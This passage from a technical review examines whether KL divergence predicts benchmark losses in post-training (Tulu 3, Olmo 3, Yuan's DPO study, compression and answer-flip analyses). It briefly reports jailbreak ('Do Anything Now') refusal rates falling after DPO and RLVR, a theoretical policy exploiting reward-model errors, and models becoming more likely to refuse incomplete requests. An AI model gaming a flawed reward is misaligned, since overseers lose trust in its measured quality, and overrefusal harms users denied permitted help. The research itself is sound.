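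PPO did cause a large loss in one of their runs on Llama 3 8B. The SFT model scored 58.6 on reasoning, and PPO with a 70B reward model raised this to 60.8. When they repeated the run with extra maths and coding prompts, reasoning fell to 40.6, coding fell to 48.2 from the SFT model's 56.4, and the average fell below the SFT model's. The same change of prompts had made little difference with Llama 2. Unlike in the TydiQA case, the training prompts here resembled the tests where scores fell, so missing coverage probably doesn't explain the loss. The reward model may have scored responses to those prompts unreliably.

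Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO for longer than usual. AlpacaEval scores kept rising, while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell. Policies trained with the larger reward model did well at lower KL coefficients than policies trained with the 13B one, so a coefficient that works for one reward model may be too low for another.

### Scores after each stage of Tulu 3

A year after Tulu 2, Ai2 added a final stage of RLVR in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Training started from Llama 3.1 and used SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then a version of DPO, then PPO on about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage rewarded correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems and compliance with checkable instructions like those in IFEval.

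In the table, ↓ marks a score lower than at the previous stage. PopQA tests knowledge of obscure people and things, and the safety score is the average of six tests.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 ↓ | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 ↓ |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 ↓ | 48.6 | 46.3 ↓ | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 ↓ | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 ↓ |
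| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 68.7 ↓ | 69.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 ↓ | 74.3 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 ↓ | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 ↓ | 92.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 ↓ | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 ↓ |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
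| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 ↓ | 85.5 ↓ | 94.4 | 89.0 ↓ | 88.3 ↓ |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The average rose at every step except the last one at 70B, where it stayed level. The larger losses again came during DPO, when safety fell by about six points at 8B and five at 70B, and DROP fell by three at 70B. No score fell by more than 1.7 points during RLVR. There is no column for the base model, so losses from SFT can't be calculated from these scores.

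RLVR's small gain in the 8B average came entirely from the tests it targeted. GSM8K, MATH and IFEval rose by 2.1 points on average, while the other nine tests fell by an average of 0.2. At 70B, the three targeted tests gained 0.4 and the other nine lost 0.1. These losses are very small and may only be noise. Five SFT runs at 8B that differed only in their random seed had averages from 59.8 to 60.1, and three at 70B ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

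Safety is the exception. On 300 "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, the 8B model refused harmful requests 88.3% of the time after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. The drop after RLVR amounts to 23 prompts, even though that stage trained only on maths and checkable instructions. Part of the overall decline may be because the model became less likely to refuse requests in general, since its score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, improved at both steps.

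Lambert and colleagues also kept some tests unseen during development. On BigCodeBench's 148 hardest programming tasks, the 8B model scored 11.5% after SFT, 9.5% after DPO and 7.4% after RLVR (17, 14 and 11 tasks), although the average over all the held-out tests rose at each stage. Only the 70B model, which rose from 12.2% to 21.6%, supports their claim that the later stages still improve coding on harder unseen tests.

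Three details make the stage table less reliable than it looks:

- The SFT columns describe the best of several seeds, which slightly exaggerates any loss in the next stage.
- Ai2 saved RLVR models at intervals and kept the one that did best on development tests. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but they tended to do worse on other tests, so Ai2 did not release them. The final column is therefore a run chosen partly because it had lost little.
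- Some scores differ between tables. For the 70B model, DPO raises BIG-Bench Hard from 82.6 to 84.8 in the table above, but another table in the same paper shows a fall from 82.7 to 81.8.

RL can reverse a loss from an earlier stage, as it did in the 405B model. The model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, then rose to 67.3 after 75 steps of RLVR on MATH problems alone. The reward produced this gain, which required the model to move away from its DPO reference. HumanEval fell from 97.2 to 95.9 during RLVR.

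### What happened as KL grew

Lambert and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in both later stages. In the preference stage, they trained an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7 on UltraFeedback, using length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length in tokens. For a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 5 in this method acts like 0.025 in ordinary DPO.

| KL coefficient | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
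|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Unlike in the InstructGPT sweep, a stronger penalty restored the average here, but only to 55.7, the SFT model's score. Training for one epoch instead of three, at a coefficient of 5, raised it above that score. Both changes presumably kept the model closer to its reference. If so, distance alone doesn't explain why their results differed, though the paper gives no KL values for these runs.

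Tulu 3 does measure KL for RLVR. It runs PPO separately on GSM8K, MATH and instruction-following, with KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and further GSM8K experiments go down to 0.001. A correct answer earns a reward of 10, so a coefficient of 0.05 here is equivalent to 0.005 in a paper that gives a reward of 1.

On all three tasks, some runs beat the starting model on the test for that task. Lower KL penalty coefficients led to larger KL, as expected. Larger KL didn't necessarily bring higher reward on GSM8K or MATH, and it usually came with a lower average across all the tests. One set of GSM8K runs compared two ways of initializing PPO's value model (the network that predicts future reward). With both, runs first improved on the starting model, and then the average dropped substantially as KL grew.

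This comes closer than most published plots to the evidence needed on RLHF, because it compares benchmark scores with the same reverse KL that the penalty controls. It supports the idea that KL and benchmark loss rise together, but there is an exception. In another set of GSM8K runs, which tested whether to add a reward model's score to the checkable reward, the run with the largest KL had the highest average benchmark score. That average includes GSM8K, so a gain on the target can mask some of the losses elsewhere. With 12 tests, a 3-point gain on GSM8K cancels out a total loss of 3 points across the others.

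The starting model also affected the distance from the reference. At the same coefficient, PPO could bring an SFT model and a DPO model to the same reward on GSM8K, but the SFT model moved further from its reference. *RL's Razor* would predict this, because the SFT model started with fewer correct answers.

The final 8B run used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. For the final 70B run, the paper gives 0.07 in a table and 0.7 in the text. KL stayed well below 1 nat throughout, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the low learning rate. With a higher learning rate, KL could rise sharply early in training, and average scores fell noticeably. The run that stayed close to the reference policy changed no score in the stage table by more than 0.7 points, including the three it was meant to improve.

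### Ai2's next recipe drops the penalty

*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same order of SFT, preference tuning and RL for its two main lines of models, "Think" for explicit reasoning and "Instruct" for conversation. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the RL stage trains on about 105,000 prompts using a variant of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

The Olmo 3 models should make it easier to separate the stages than Tulu 3 did, because they include "RL-Zero" models, which Ai2 trained with RL directly from the base model. Any skill these models lose relative to the base model must have been lost during RL, and their KL from the base model comes from RL alone. The Instruct models are harder to analyze because their SFT stage starts from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. A loss in an Instruct model therefore has to be divided among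 four stages, since two rounds of SFT come before DPO and RL.

*Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models whose developers have released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Apertus's developers ran RL before DPO, the reverse of Ai2's order, so comparing the models could help show whether DPO does more damage because of the method itself or because of its place in the sequence. Researchers can use these checkpoints to measure KL between neighbouring stages on the benchmark questions and compare it with the change in score.

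## Skills that fall while KL divergence stays small

The last stage of Tulu 3's 70B training kept KL well below 1 nat and barely changed any score. Other models have lost more at a KL that also looked small. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a November 2026 study by the independent researcher Ye Yuan, reports a model that lost 30 points on a simple routing task. Its KL from the reference policy, measured on a different task, stayed below 0.1 nats per token.

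### A 30-point loss after a short DPO run

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to work with American companies' financial filings. Yuan first used SFT on 862 examples to produce the reference policy, then applied length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term. This term kept training the model on the preferred answers so that their probability would not fall. The added LoRA weights amounted to 0.034% of the model.

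Of the 549 preference pairs, 378 contrasted a long analytical answer with a shorter copy that lacked its numbers and dates, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The other 171 contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three skills on 160 questions each:

- **Extraction:** copy a company's stock ticker, a section number and a filing date from a passage into JSON, a standard format for structured data.
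- **Tool calls:** choose one of eight tools and fill in its arguments, also in JSON.
- **Routing:** reply with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

Only tool calls appeared in the preference data.

A small, noisy study can easily fail to detect a drop and report that nothing was lost. Yuan guarded against this with an equivalence test, which counts a skill as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. Yuan fixed this rule before running six of the eight random seeds. (The other two repeated pilot runs, and leaving them out changes no verdict.)

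| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | 90% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Extraction passed the test. Tool calls narrowly failed it, because a second interval that allows for variation between questions reached −5.31. Routing got worse with every seed, by 17 to 45 points.

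Yuan saved checkpoints when the DPO margin, which measures how strongly the model favours preferred answers, first reached 1, 3 and 5. The margin averaged 6.7 at the end of training. The last column of the table below gives KL divergence on extraction, in nats per token.

| Checkpoint | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels | KL on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | 0.022 |
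| Margin 3 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 0.057 |
| Margin 5 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| End | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | 0.082 |

Routing accuracy fell by 12 points before margin 1 and by another 23 points between margins 1 and 3, as KL on extraction rose from 0.022 to 0.057. After margin 3, extraction KL rose by almost 50% while routing accuracy recovered slightly, so extraction KL would have been a poor warning signal for routing.

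One apparent collapse was a scoring error. At margin 3, the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Strict matching marked these answers wrong, which put mean extraction accuracy across the seeds at 0.616. When the scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 0.988. Yuan had found the problem in a pilot run and corrected the scorer before the main runs. The share of answers in the short form fell from 37% to 9% by the end of training.

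That explanation does not apply to the routing errors. At margin 3, the model often invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which a program expecting one of five labels could not use. By the end, most of its errors were valid labels for the wrong category.

### What the small KL does and does not cover

Yuan measured KL only on extraction, the one skill that passed the equivalence test. The study therefore doesn't show that the model stayed close to its reference on routing questions, and other measurements suggest that it didn't. Yuan found that after DPO, a typical token of the correct answer was about 1.2 times less probable for extraction, 2.8 times less probable for tool calls, and 4.3 times less probable for routing labels.

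Forward KL averages these falls in log probability over the reference policy's own answers. The reference policy got 94% of the routing questions right, so forward KL was probably many times larger on routing than on extraction. Even so, the size of these falls doesn't predict the size of the benchmark losses. The log probability of routing labels fell only 1.4 times as much as that of tool calls, but routing accuracy fell almost nine times as much.

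The two JSON tasks may have held up better because their required fields leave fewer ways to go wrong. Of the 45 wrong tool calls that DPO introduced across all seeds, 35 had the wrong ticker, which the model had to fill in freely. Yuan also suggests that training towards long prose does the most harm to a task whose answer is a single label. The tasks also differed in SFT, which included 130 routing examples and none in the extraction format. That would fit Padmanabhan and colleagues' finding that further training mostly erodes skills acquired in post-training. But SFT also included 276 tool-call examples, and tool calls held up fairly well. Three tasks are too few to choose between these explanations.

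The result may also not carry over to PPO, since training on a policy's own samples seems to do less damage. Yuan's model was small, its preference pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, and every run included the added SFT term. Yuan also trained and tested the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits but measured KL with uncompressed weights. The DPO margin was 2.4 times as large in the compressed model, so its KL may have been larger too.

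### How an average hides a local change

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and training reduces this to 10%. If nothing else about its answers changes, the KL on that question is

0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats

If this happens on 1 prompt in 100 and the policy is unchanged on the rest, mean KL is only 0.018 nats. Average accuracy across all prompts drops by 0.8 percentage points, but accuracy on a benchmark containing only the affected kind of question drops from 90% to 10%. If the prompts used to measure KL include no questions of that kind, the measured KL is zero.

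Average KL can also be small when a few tokens within a single response change a lot. If 6 tokens in a 300-token answer have a KL of 1 nat each and the other 294 have a KL of zero, the average is 0.02 nats per token. Those six tokens may determine which method the model uses to solve a problem.

RLVR seems to concentrate its changes in a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed log 2, to compare Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on maths. Next-token probabilities were almost identical to the original's at more than 83% of positions in the version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in the version trained under tighter constraints.

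The team then inserted a small fraction of the RL model's token choices into the original model's answers, which gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the RL model's answers removed the gain. This experiment concerns a skill that training improved, but a loss could mathematically be just as concentrated in a few tokens.

### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

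As the bound from Luo and colleagues shows, a small KL does guarantee something if it is measured on the test's own questions. The bound is an application of Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance, the largest gap between two models' probabilities for any set of answers. The correct answers to a question are one such set, so on average over the questions

drop in accuracy ≤ √(KL/2)

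where KL is the mean per response, in either direction.

| KL per response (nats) | Largest possible drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.08 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 or more | 100 points |

In the example above, the single damaged question has a KL of 1.76 nats. The inequality allows a drop of up to 94 points on that question, which is quite tight, since the actual drop is 80. Over all 100 prompts, the inequality allows a drop of up to 9.4 points, while the actual drop is 0.8.

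RLHF runs usually reach several nats or tens of nats per response, where the inequality places no limit on how far a benchmark score can drop. Even at 1 nat, which is more than Tulu 3's final 70B run used, it allows a drop of up to 71 points. Per-token figures can make a large divergence look small, since 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 200-token answer.

However, a large KL doesn't imply a benchmark loss. A model that rewords every explanation but reaches the same final answers can have a KL of 50 nats and unchanged accuracy. *Retaining by Doing* reports a Llama model that lost nothing at a KL of 70.6.

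For Yuan's model, the inequality implies that a 30-point drop needs a KL of at least 0.18 nats per routing label. The labels are three to six tokens long, so at the extraction figure of 0.082 nats per token, each would have a KL of 0.25 to 0.49 nats, enough to allow a drop of 35 to 50 points. The routing loss could therefore have occurred even if the model had moved no further per token on routing than on extraction.

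This calculation is only a guide, because the guarantee applies to answers sampled from the model's probabilities. Yuan, like many benchmark users, always took the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, and training swaps the two. KL is only 0.0008 nats, but accuracy on that question falls from 100% to 0%. A test scored this way can fall sharply at almost any KL if the model gives right and wrong answers nearly equal probabilities on many questions.

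*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that preference training approximately preserves the facts a model has stored. The argument first limits KL for the ideal policy. That policy must do at least as well on the RL objective as the reference, which pays no penalty, so

KL ≤ gain in reward / β

A reward gain of 0.1 with a β of 0.1 allows a KL divergence of up to 1 nat, and therefore a drop of up to 71 points on a test of factual recall. Limiting the drop to 10 points at the same reward gain would take a β of 5. The argument assumes that stored knowledge depends only on how the model answers the question at hand. Real runs can also drift further from the reference policy than the ideal policy does, without gaining any reward.

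A tiny KL can't guarantee that training improves the model either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a reward model mistakenly assigns a reward of one million to a kind of answer that the reference policy produces once in a trillion responses. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference raises its average reward by 1,000 at a KL of 0.02 nats, but its real quality need not improve. Because it copies the reference the other 99.9% of the time, its accuracy on any test can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust high reward at small KL, but it doesn't explain losses like Yuan's.

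### Maths and instruction following

Outside Yuan's study, few reports of a lost skill include a measured KL. *ARMOR*, which continued maths RL past a model's best checkpoint, has one of the clearest examples in RL. At KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty delayed the fall in the AIME24 score but didn't prevent it. At 1.0, the score was stable, but the model stopped improving.

Larger coefficients reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much more slowly. The best checkpoint served as the reference policy, and adding one of its correct answers to each group of training answers largely prevented the decline. These results all concern maths, the skill the training was meant to improve, so the decline isn't a benchmark regression in the usual sense.

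Two other studies measured KL while comparing GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes a model's weights and moves them towards the versions that score best. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes a model trained on several tasks in turn. After GRPO, its MMLU score was 0.8% higher than at the start and its IFEval score was 1.3% lower. The IFEval drop came after a stage of training on yes-or-no questions. The study measured KL on the training tasks, so its results don't show how far the model had diverged from the reference policy on IFEval's instructions. The 1.3% drop could also be noise.

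*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between KL and accuracy on an earlier task under GRPO, where accuracy stayed stable. Under evolution strategies, KL grew several orders of magnitude larger than under GRPO, and accuracy on the earlier task fell as KL rose. As in *Retaining by Doing*, the method that caused more forgetting also had the larger KL.

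Pollanen's DPO experiments show a loss on exact formats, but only the coefficient β links it to KL divergence. His format score measures how strongly a model favours correct over incorrect output, averaged across four short tests, such as writing valid JSON. Mistral-7B scored +4.44 at a β of 0.0005, −0.62 at 0.001 and −1.24 at 0.1, so a high β didn't protect the format here. But about nine-tenths of the fall came between the two lowest settings, and a single test can dominate the average. At a β of 0.01, the true-or-false test scored −4.48, while the other three scored between −0.04 and +0.56.

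### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Calibration is easy to lose at small KL. If a model choosing between two answers raises the probability of the likelier one from 0.88 to 0.98, the KL is only 0.07 nats. Its accuracy when it picks the likelier answer doesn't change, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show the loss of calibration.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a shift of this size in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO and tested it on AIME24. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although it also solved more problems. When several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so rewarding only correctness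 need not push a model to put all its probability on a single response, contrary to the paper's argument.

The details of the algorithm seem to affect calibration more than RL itself does. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes. Those trained with GRPO had a calibration error of 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for PPO. GRPO normally divides each answer's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing this division also brought the error below 0.01. The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-4B learned to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell.

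*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) examines individual answers during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and finds that a substantial fraction of the wrong ones became much more probable than under the reference policy. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish these from right answers, because any answer that has become ten times more likely adds the same 2.3 nats. None of these three results links the loss of calibration to a measured KL for the whole policy, so they show that calibration can get worse in RL but not how far the models had moved from the reference when it did.

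### Translation, facts and less common languages

Translation scores fell in InstructGPT and in Lin and colleagues' OpenLLaMA-3B experiments. These results relate the scores to reward or to the KL coefficient, so they don't establish that translation fell while KL divergence was small.

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It describes training NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model, on one language at a time with GRPO and LoRA. In 39 tests on French, Hindi and Russian, which the training left out, scores rose by an average of 0.34 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, and the largest loss was 0.16 points. This is weak evidence about chat models, because NLLB-200 was still being trained to translate, and translating French is much closer to that task than to the pleasant conversation chat models are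 trained for.

For factual recall, the best evidence with a measured KL is again Tulu 3's final 70B stage, which left the PopQA score almost unchanged. The score had fallen earlier, during DPO, but there is no KL figure for that stage.

Average scores can hide losses in less common languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems in 11 languages, usually one language per run, without a KL penalty. Averaged over the models, training on English problems raised scores on unfamiliar tasks in all 14 languages tested, by between 5.9 points in Swahili and 9.7 in Korean. But some combinations of model and training language caused severe losses on such tasks in other languages. The study relates these losses to the choice of model and language, and they can't be matched to KL values.

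In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models fine-tuned to reason in Greek at first seemed to have lost some commonsense ability, but the drop was an artefact of answer format. The only loss the study counts as genuine was in following the required format. This evidence also comes only from scores.

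## Whether a lower score means a lost skill

The Greek models seemed to have lost a skill that they still had. It is also easy to miss a real loss, because a model can lose many answers it used to get right and still keep its score by gaining about as many others.

A model that scores 60% on a test of 1,000 questions might, after training, fail 80 questions that it used to get right and get 70 right that it used to fail. Its score would fall by one point, to 59%, although 15% of its answers would have changed between right and wrong.

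### A small fall with many changed answers

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat 7B on 6,400 general instruction examples lowered its accuracy on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 54.1% to 52.0%. Yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions.

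This disagreement includes switches from one wrong option to another, so Kalajdzievski overstates the change in saying that the new model succeeds or fails on a different 32.8% of the questions. Given the net loss of 2.1 points, the model can have gone from right to wrong on at most about 17% of the questions and from wrong to right on at most about 15%. These limits are still far larger than the net loss.

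Kalajdzievski measures forgetting by how badly the new model predicts the old model's output on Wikipedia text, which is close to forward KL. This measure was almost a linear function of the fine-tuning loss (R² of 0.95 and 0.97 on two datasets), regardless of how many weights were trainable. But it also rises when the new model corrects a mistake the old one made, so it measures how much the model has changed rather than whether it has lost a skill.

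### Which number should follow KL

Suppose each of the 150 changed answers in the example went from a 90% chance of being right to 10%, or the reverse. Either way, the KL is again 1.76 nats per answer, so the mean KL over the whole test is 0.26 nats. A model that lost 10 answers this way and gained none would show the same one-point fall at a mean KL of only 0.018 nats.

The 15% of answers that changed should track KL, provided KL is measured on the test's own questions. The 8% that were lost should track KL only if losses make up a fairly constant share of the changes, and the one-point fall in the score need not track it.

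Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write this as an identity:

change in score = (changed answers / all questions) · (2f − 1)

where f is the share of changes that are improvements. In the example, f is 70/150, which gives 0.15 × (−0.067), or −0.01.

This idea was tested on quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Among the 17 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B closest to the original, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers and zero with the average score. For a second model, the corresponding figures were 0.55 and a non-significant −0.24. Among heavily compressed versions, KL predicted the score well (−0.80 and −0.94 for the two models), because most changed answers went from right to wrong. A plot that mixes barely damaged and badly damaged models can therefore show a strong correlation that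 doesn't help in choosing among the barely damaged ones.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had already found that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On MMLU, the rank correlation between these switches and KL was 0.98. They explain that gains and losses nearly cancel because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 Chat 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones, and a wrong answer that changes has at least a fair chance of becoming right.

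KL alone doesn't determine how many of a model's predictions change, or whether its accuracy falls. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed models with their originals. For a given model and text, the share of positions where the most likely next token changed was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts. On one model, two ways of removing weights gave the same KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed almost the same number of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

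Felicio warns that the compression results may not carry over to fine-tuning, which, unlike compression, pushes a model in a particular direction. But a net drop in score after fine-tuning is still losses minus gains. The correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* is calculated from net drops, so some of the scatter may come from gains that cancelled losses.

### Answers lost and gained in post-training

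Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study that counts how individual answers change after post-training, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions. Each pair was a model before and after a stage of training, and for each pair they counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

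Guessing produces both kinds of change, so they subtract an estimate of its effect. With accuracy a before training, b after it, and k options per question, the estimate is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b)

The first factor is the share of questions the old model got right by luck, and the second is the new model's error rate. With four options per question, the estimate for the example is 5.5%. Subtracting it reduces the losses from 8% to 2.5% and the gains from 7% to 1.5%.

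These are some of their corrected totals, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Training since the earlier model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | RL for reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on another model's reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 |
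| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | RL on maths (GRPO) | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Further RL for reasoning | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron code model, 7B | SFT on code reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

QwQ-32B gained about five points overall, but very unevenly. On free-form maths problems it lost 1.1% and gained 54.8%. On questions about sports and film recommendations, grouped under the label "culture", it lost 15.7% and gained 2.9%.

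Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which start from the same base model, lost almost the same share of answers. This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, but these are finished models from different developers, trained on different data and with different methods. Breadth of data appeared to matter more, since models trained only on maths or code usually lost the most. The study can't isolate the effect of preference training, because it compares the instruction-tuned models only with their base models.

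It doesn't measure KL either, but it reports how much some models' weights changed. OpenThinker3-7B's weights changed by about 20% of their original size, and the model lost 8.4% of answers. OpenThinker-7B, trained from the same starting model, changed by only 1.8% but lost 12.6%. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting.

The correction for guessing is probably too small. Suppose a model reliably answers 467 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses among four options on the other 533, for a score of about 600. If it takes the test twice with fresh guesses, about 100 answers will go from right to wrong and 100 the other way. The formula subtracts only 53 of each because it uses the overall error rate of 40%, but guesses are wrong 75% of the time. It would therefore show 4.7% forgetting in a model that hadn't changed. Harmon and colleagues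 repeated the count using only answers on which two random seeds agreed, and the pattern across models stayed the same, so their comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute levels.

### How a change of format lowers a score

Most older benchmarks were designed for pretrained models, which continue a text rather than reply to a user. Three features of these tests can lower the score of a model that has learned to chat.

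The first is where the test software ends the answer. After a few worked examples, a pretrained model often answers the question and then writes a new question of its own, so the software may cut the output at the first line break. If a chat model opens with a sentence about how it will approach the problem and then starts a new line, the software cuts off the answer that follows.

Other tests don't have the model write anything. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) explains that they commonly compute each option's average log probability per token and pick the option with the highest average. Suppose a one-token option has a log probability of −2 and a four-token option has a total of −6. Averaging favours the longer option (−1.5 against −2), while using the total would favour the shorter one. Every bare option is unlikely for a chat model that normally replies in a full sentence, so the result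 depends on the probabilities of text the model would hardly ever write.

Worked examples in the prompt can also make a score misleading. Nikolić and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B five MMLU examples and told it to output only the letter. It started reasoning instead, and the software often failed to find an answer, even though the model generally seemed able to answer correctly. This happened with both the original and the compressed versions, so they left MMLU out of that model's average.

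Narrow training can make such failures more common. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test required the letter beside it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's 21.4% loss came from responses that ignored the prompt, some of which were random text in several languages. The specialised base models also appeared to forget a great deal when tested with a chat prompt, but much less when given worked examples.

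Unlike gains that cancel losses, a change of format can make a score follow KL *too* well. Suppose the reference policy replies with a bare letter 90% of the time and the trained policy only 5% of the time, and both always choose the same option. The change of style alone has a KL of

0.05 · log(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.1) = 2.0 nats

If a model learned during RLHF to put extra words around its multiple-choice answers, its scores would collapse under a grader that accepts only bare letters, and the drop would grow with KL throughout training. The plot would look like strong evidence of forgetting even though the model had forgotten nothing. Anthropic raised a related doubt about listing the answer options in its prompts.

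### Behaviour that accuracy misses

A change in answer format can still be a loss for someone whose program needs a single letter. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) therefore separate what a model can do from what it does by default and how reliably it follows a required format. They trained seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, then ran 28 benchmarks with three seeds. They report percentage changes relative to the original model's scores, not differences in points.

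After legal training, the 80B Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

The training method mattered a lot. With the same amount and mix of data, SFT lowered the average across capabilities by 12.7% and DPO by 2.7%. In the legal runs, the biggest multilingual loss was 29.4% with SFT and about 9% with DPO. SFT also made the Llama models' answers 36% less wordy and made Gemma models much more likely to refuse requests that lacked some information. Applying DPO after SFT reversed part of the losses, and for Llama it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. GRPO, tested only on the medium-sized models, resembled DPO on average, but some models got noticeably worse at following formats and protocols.

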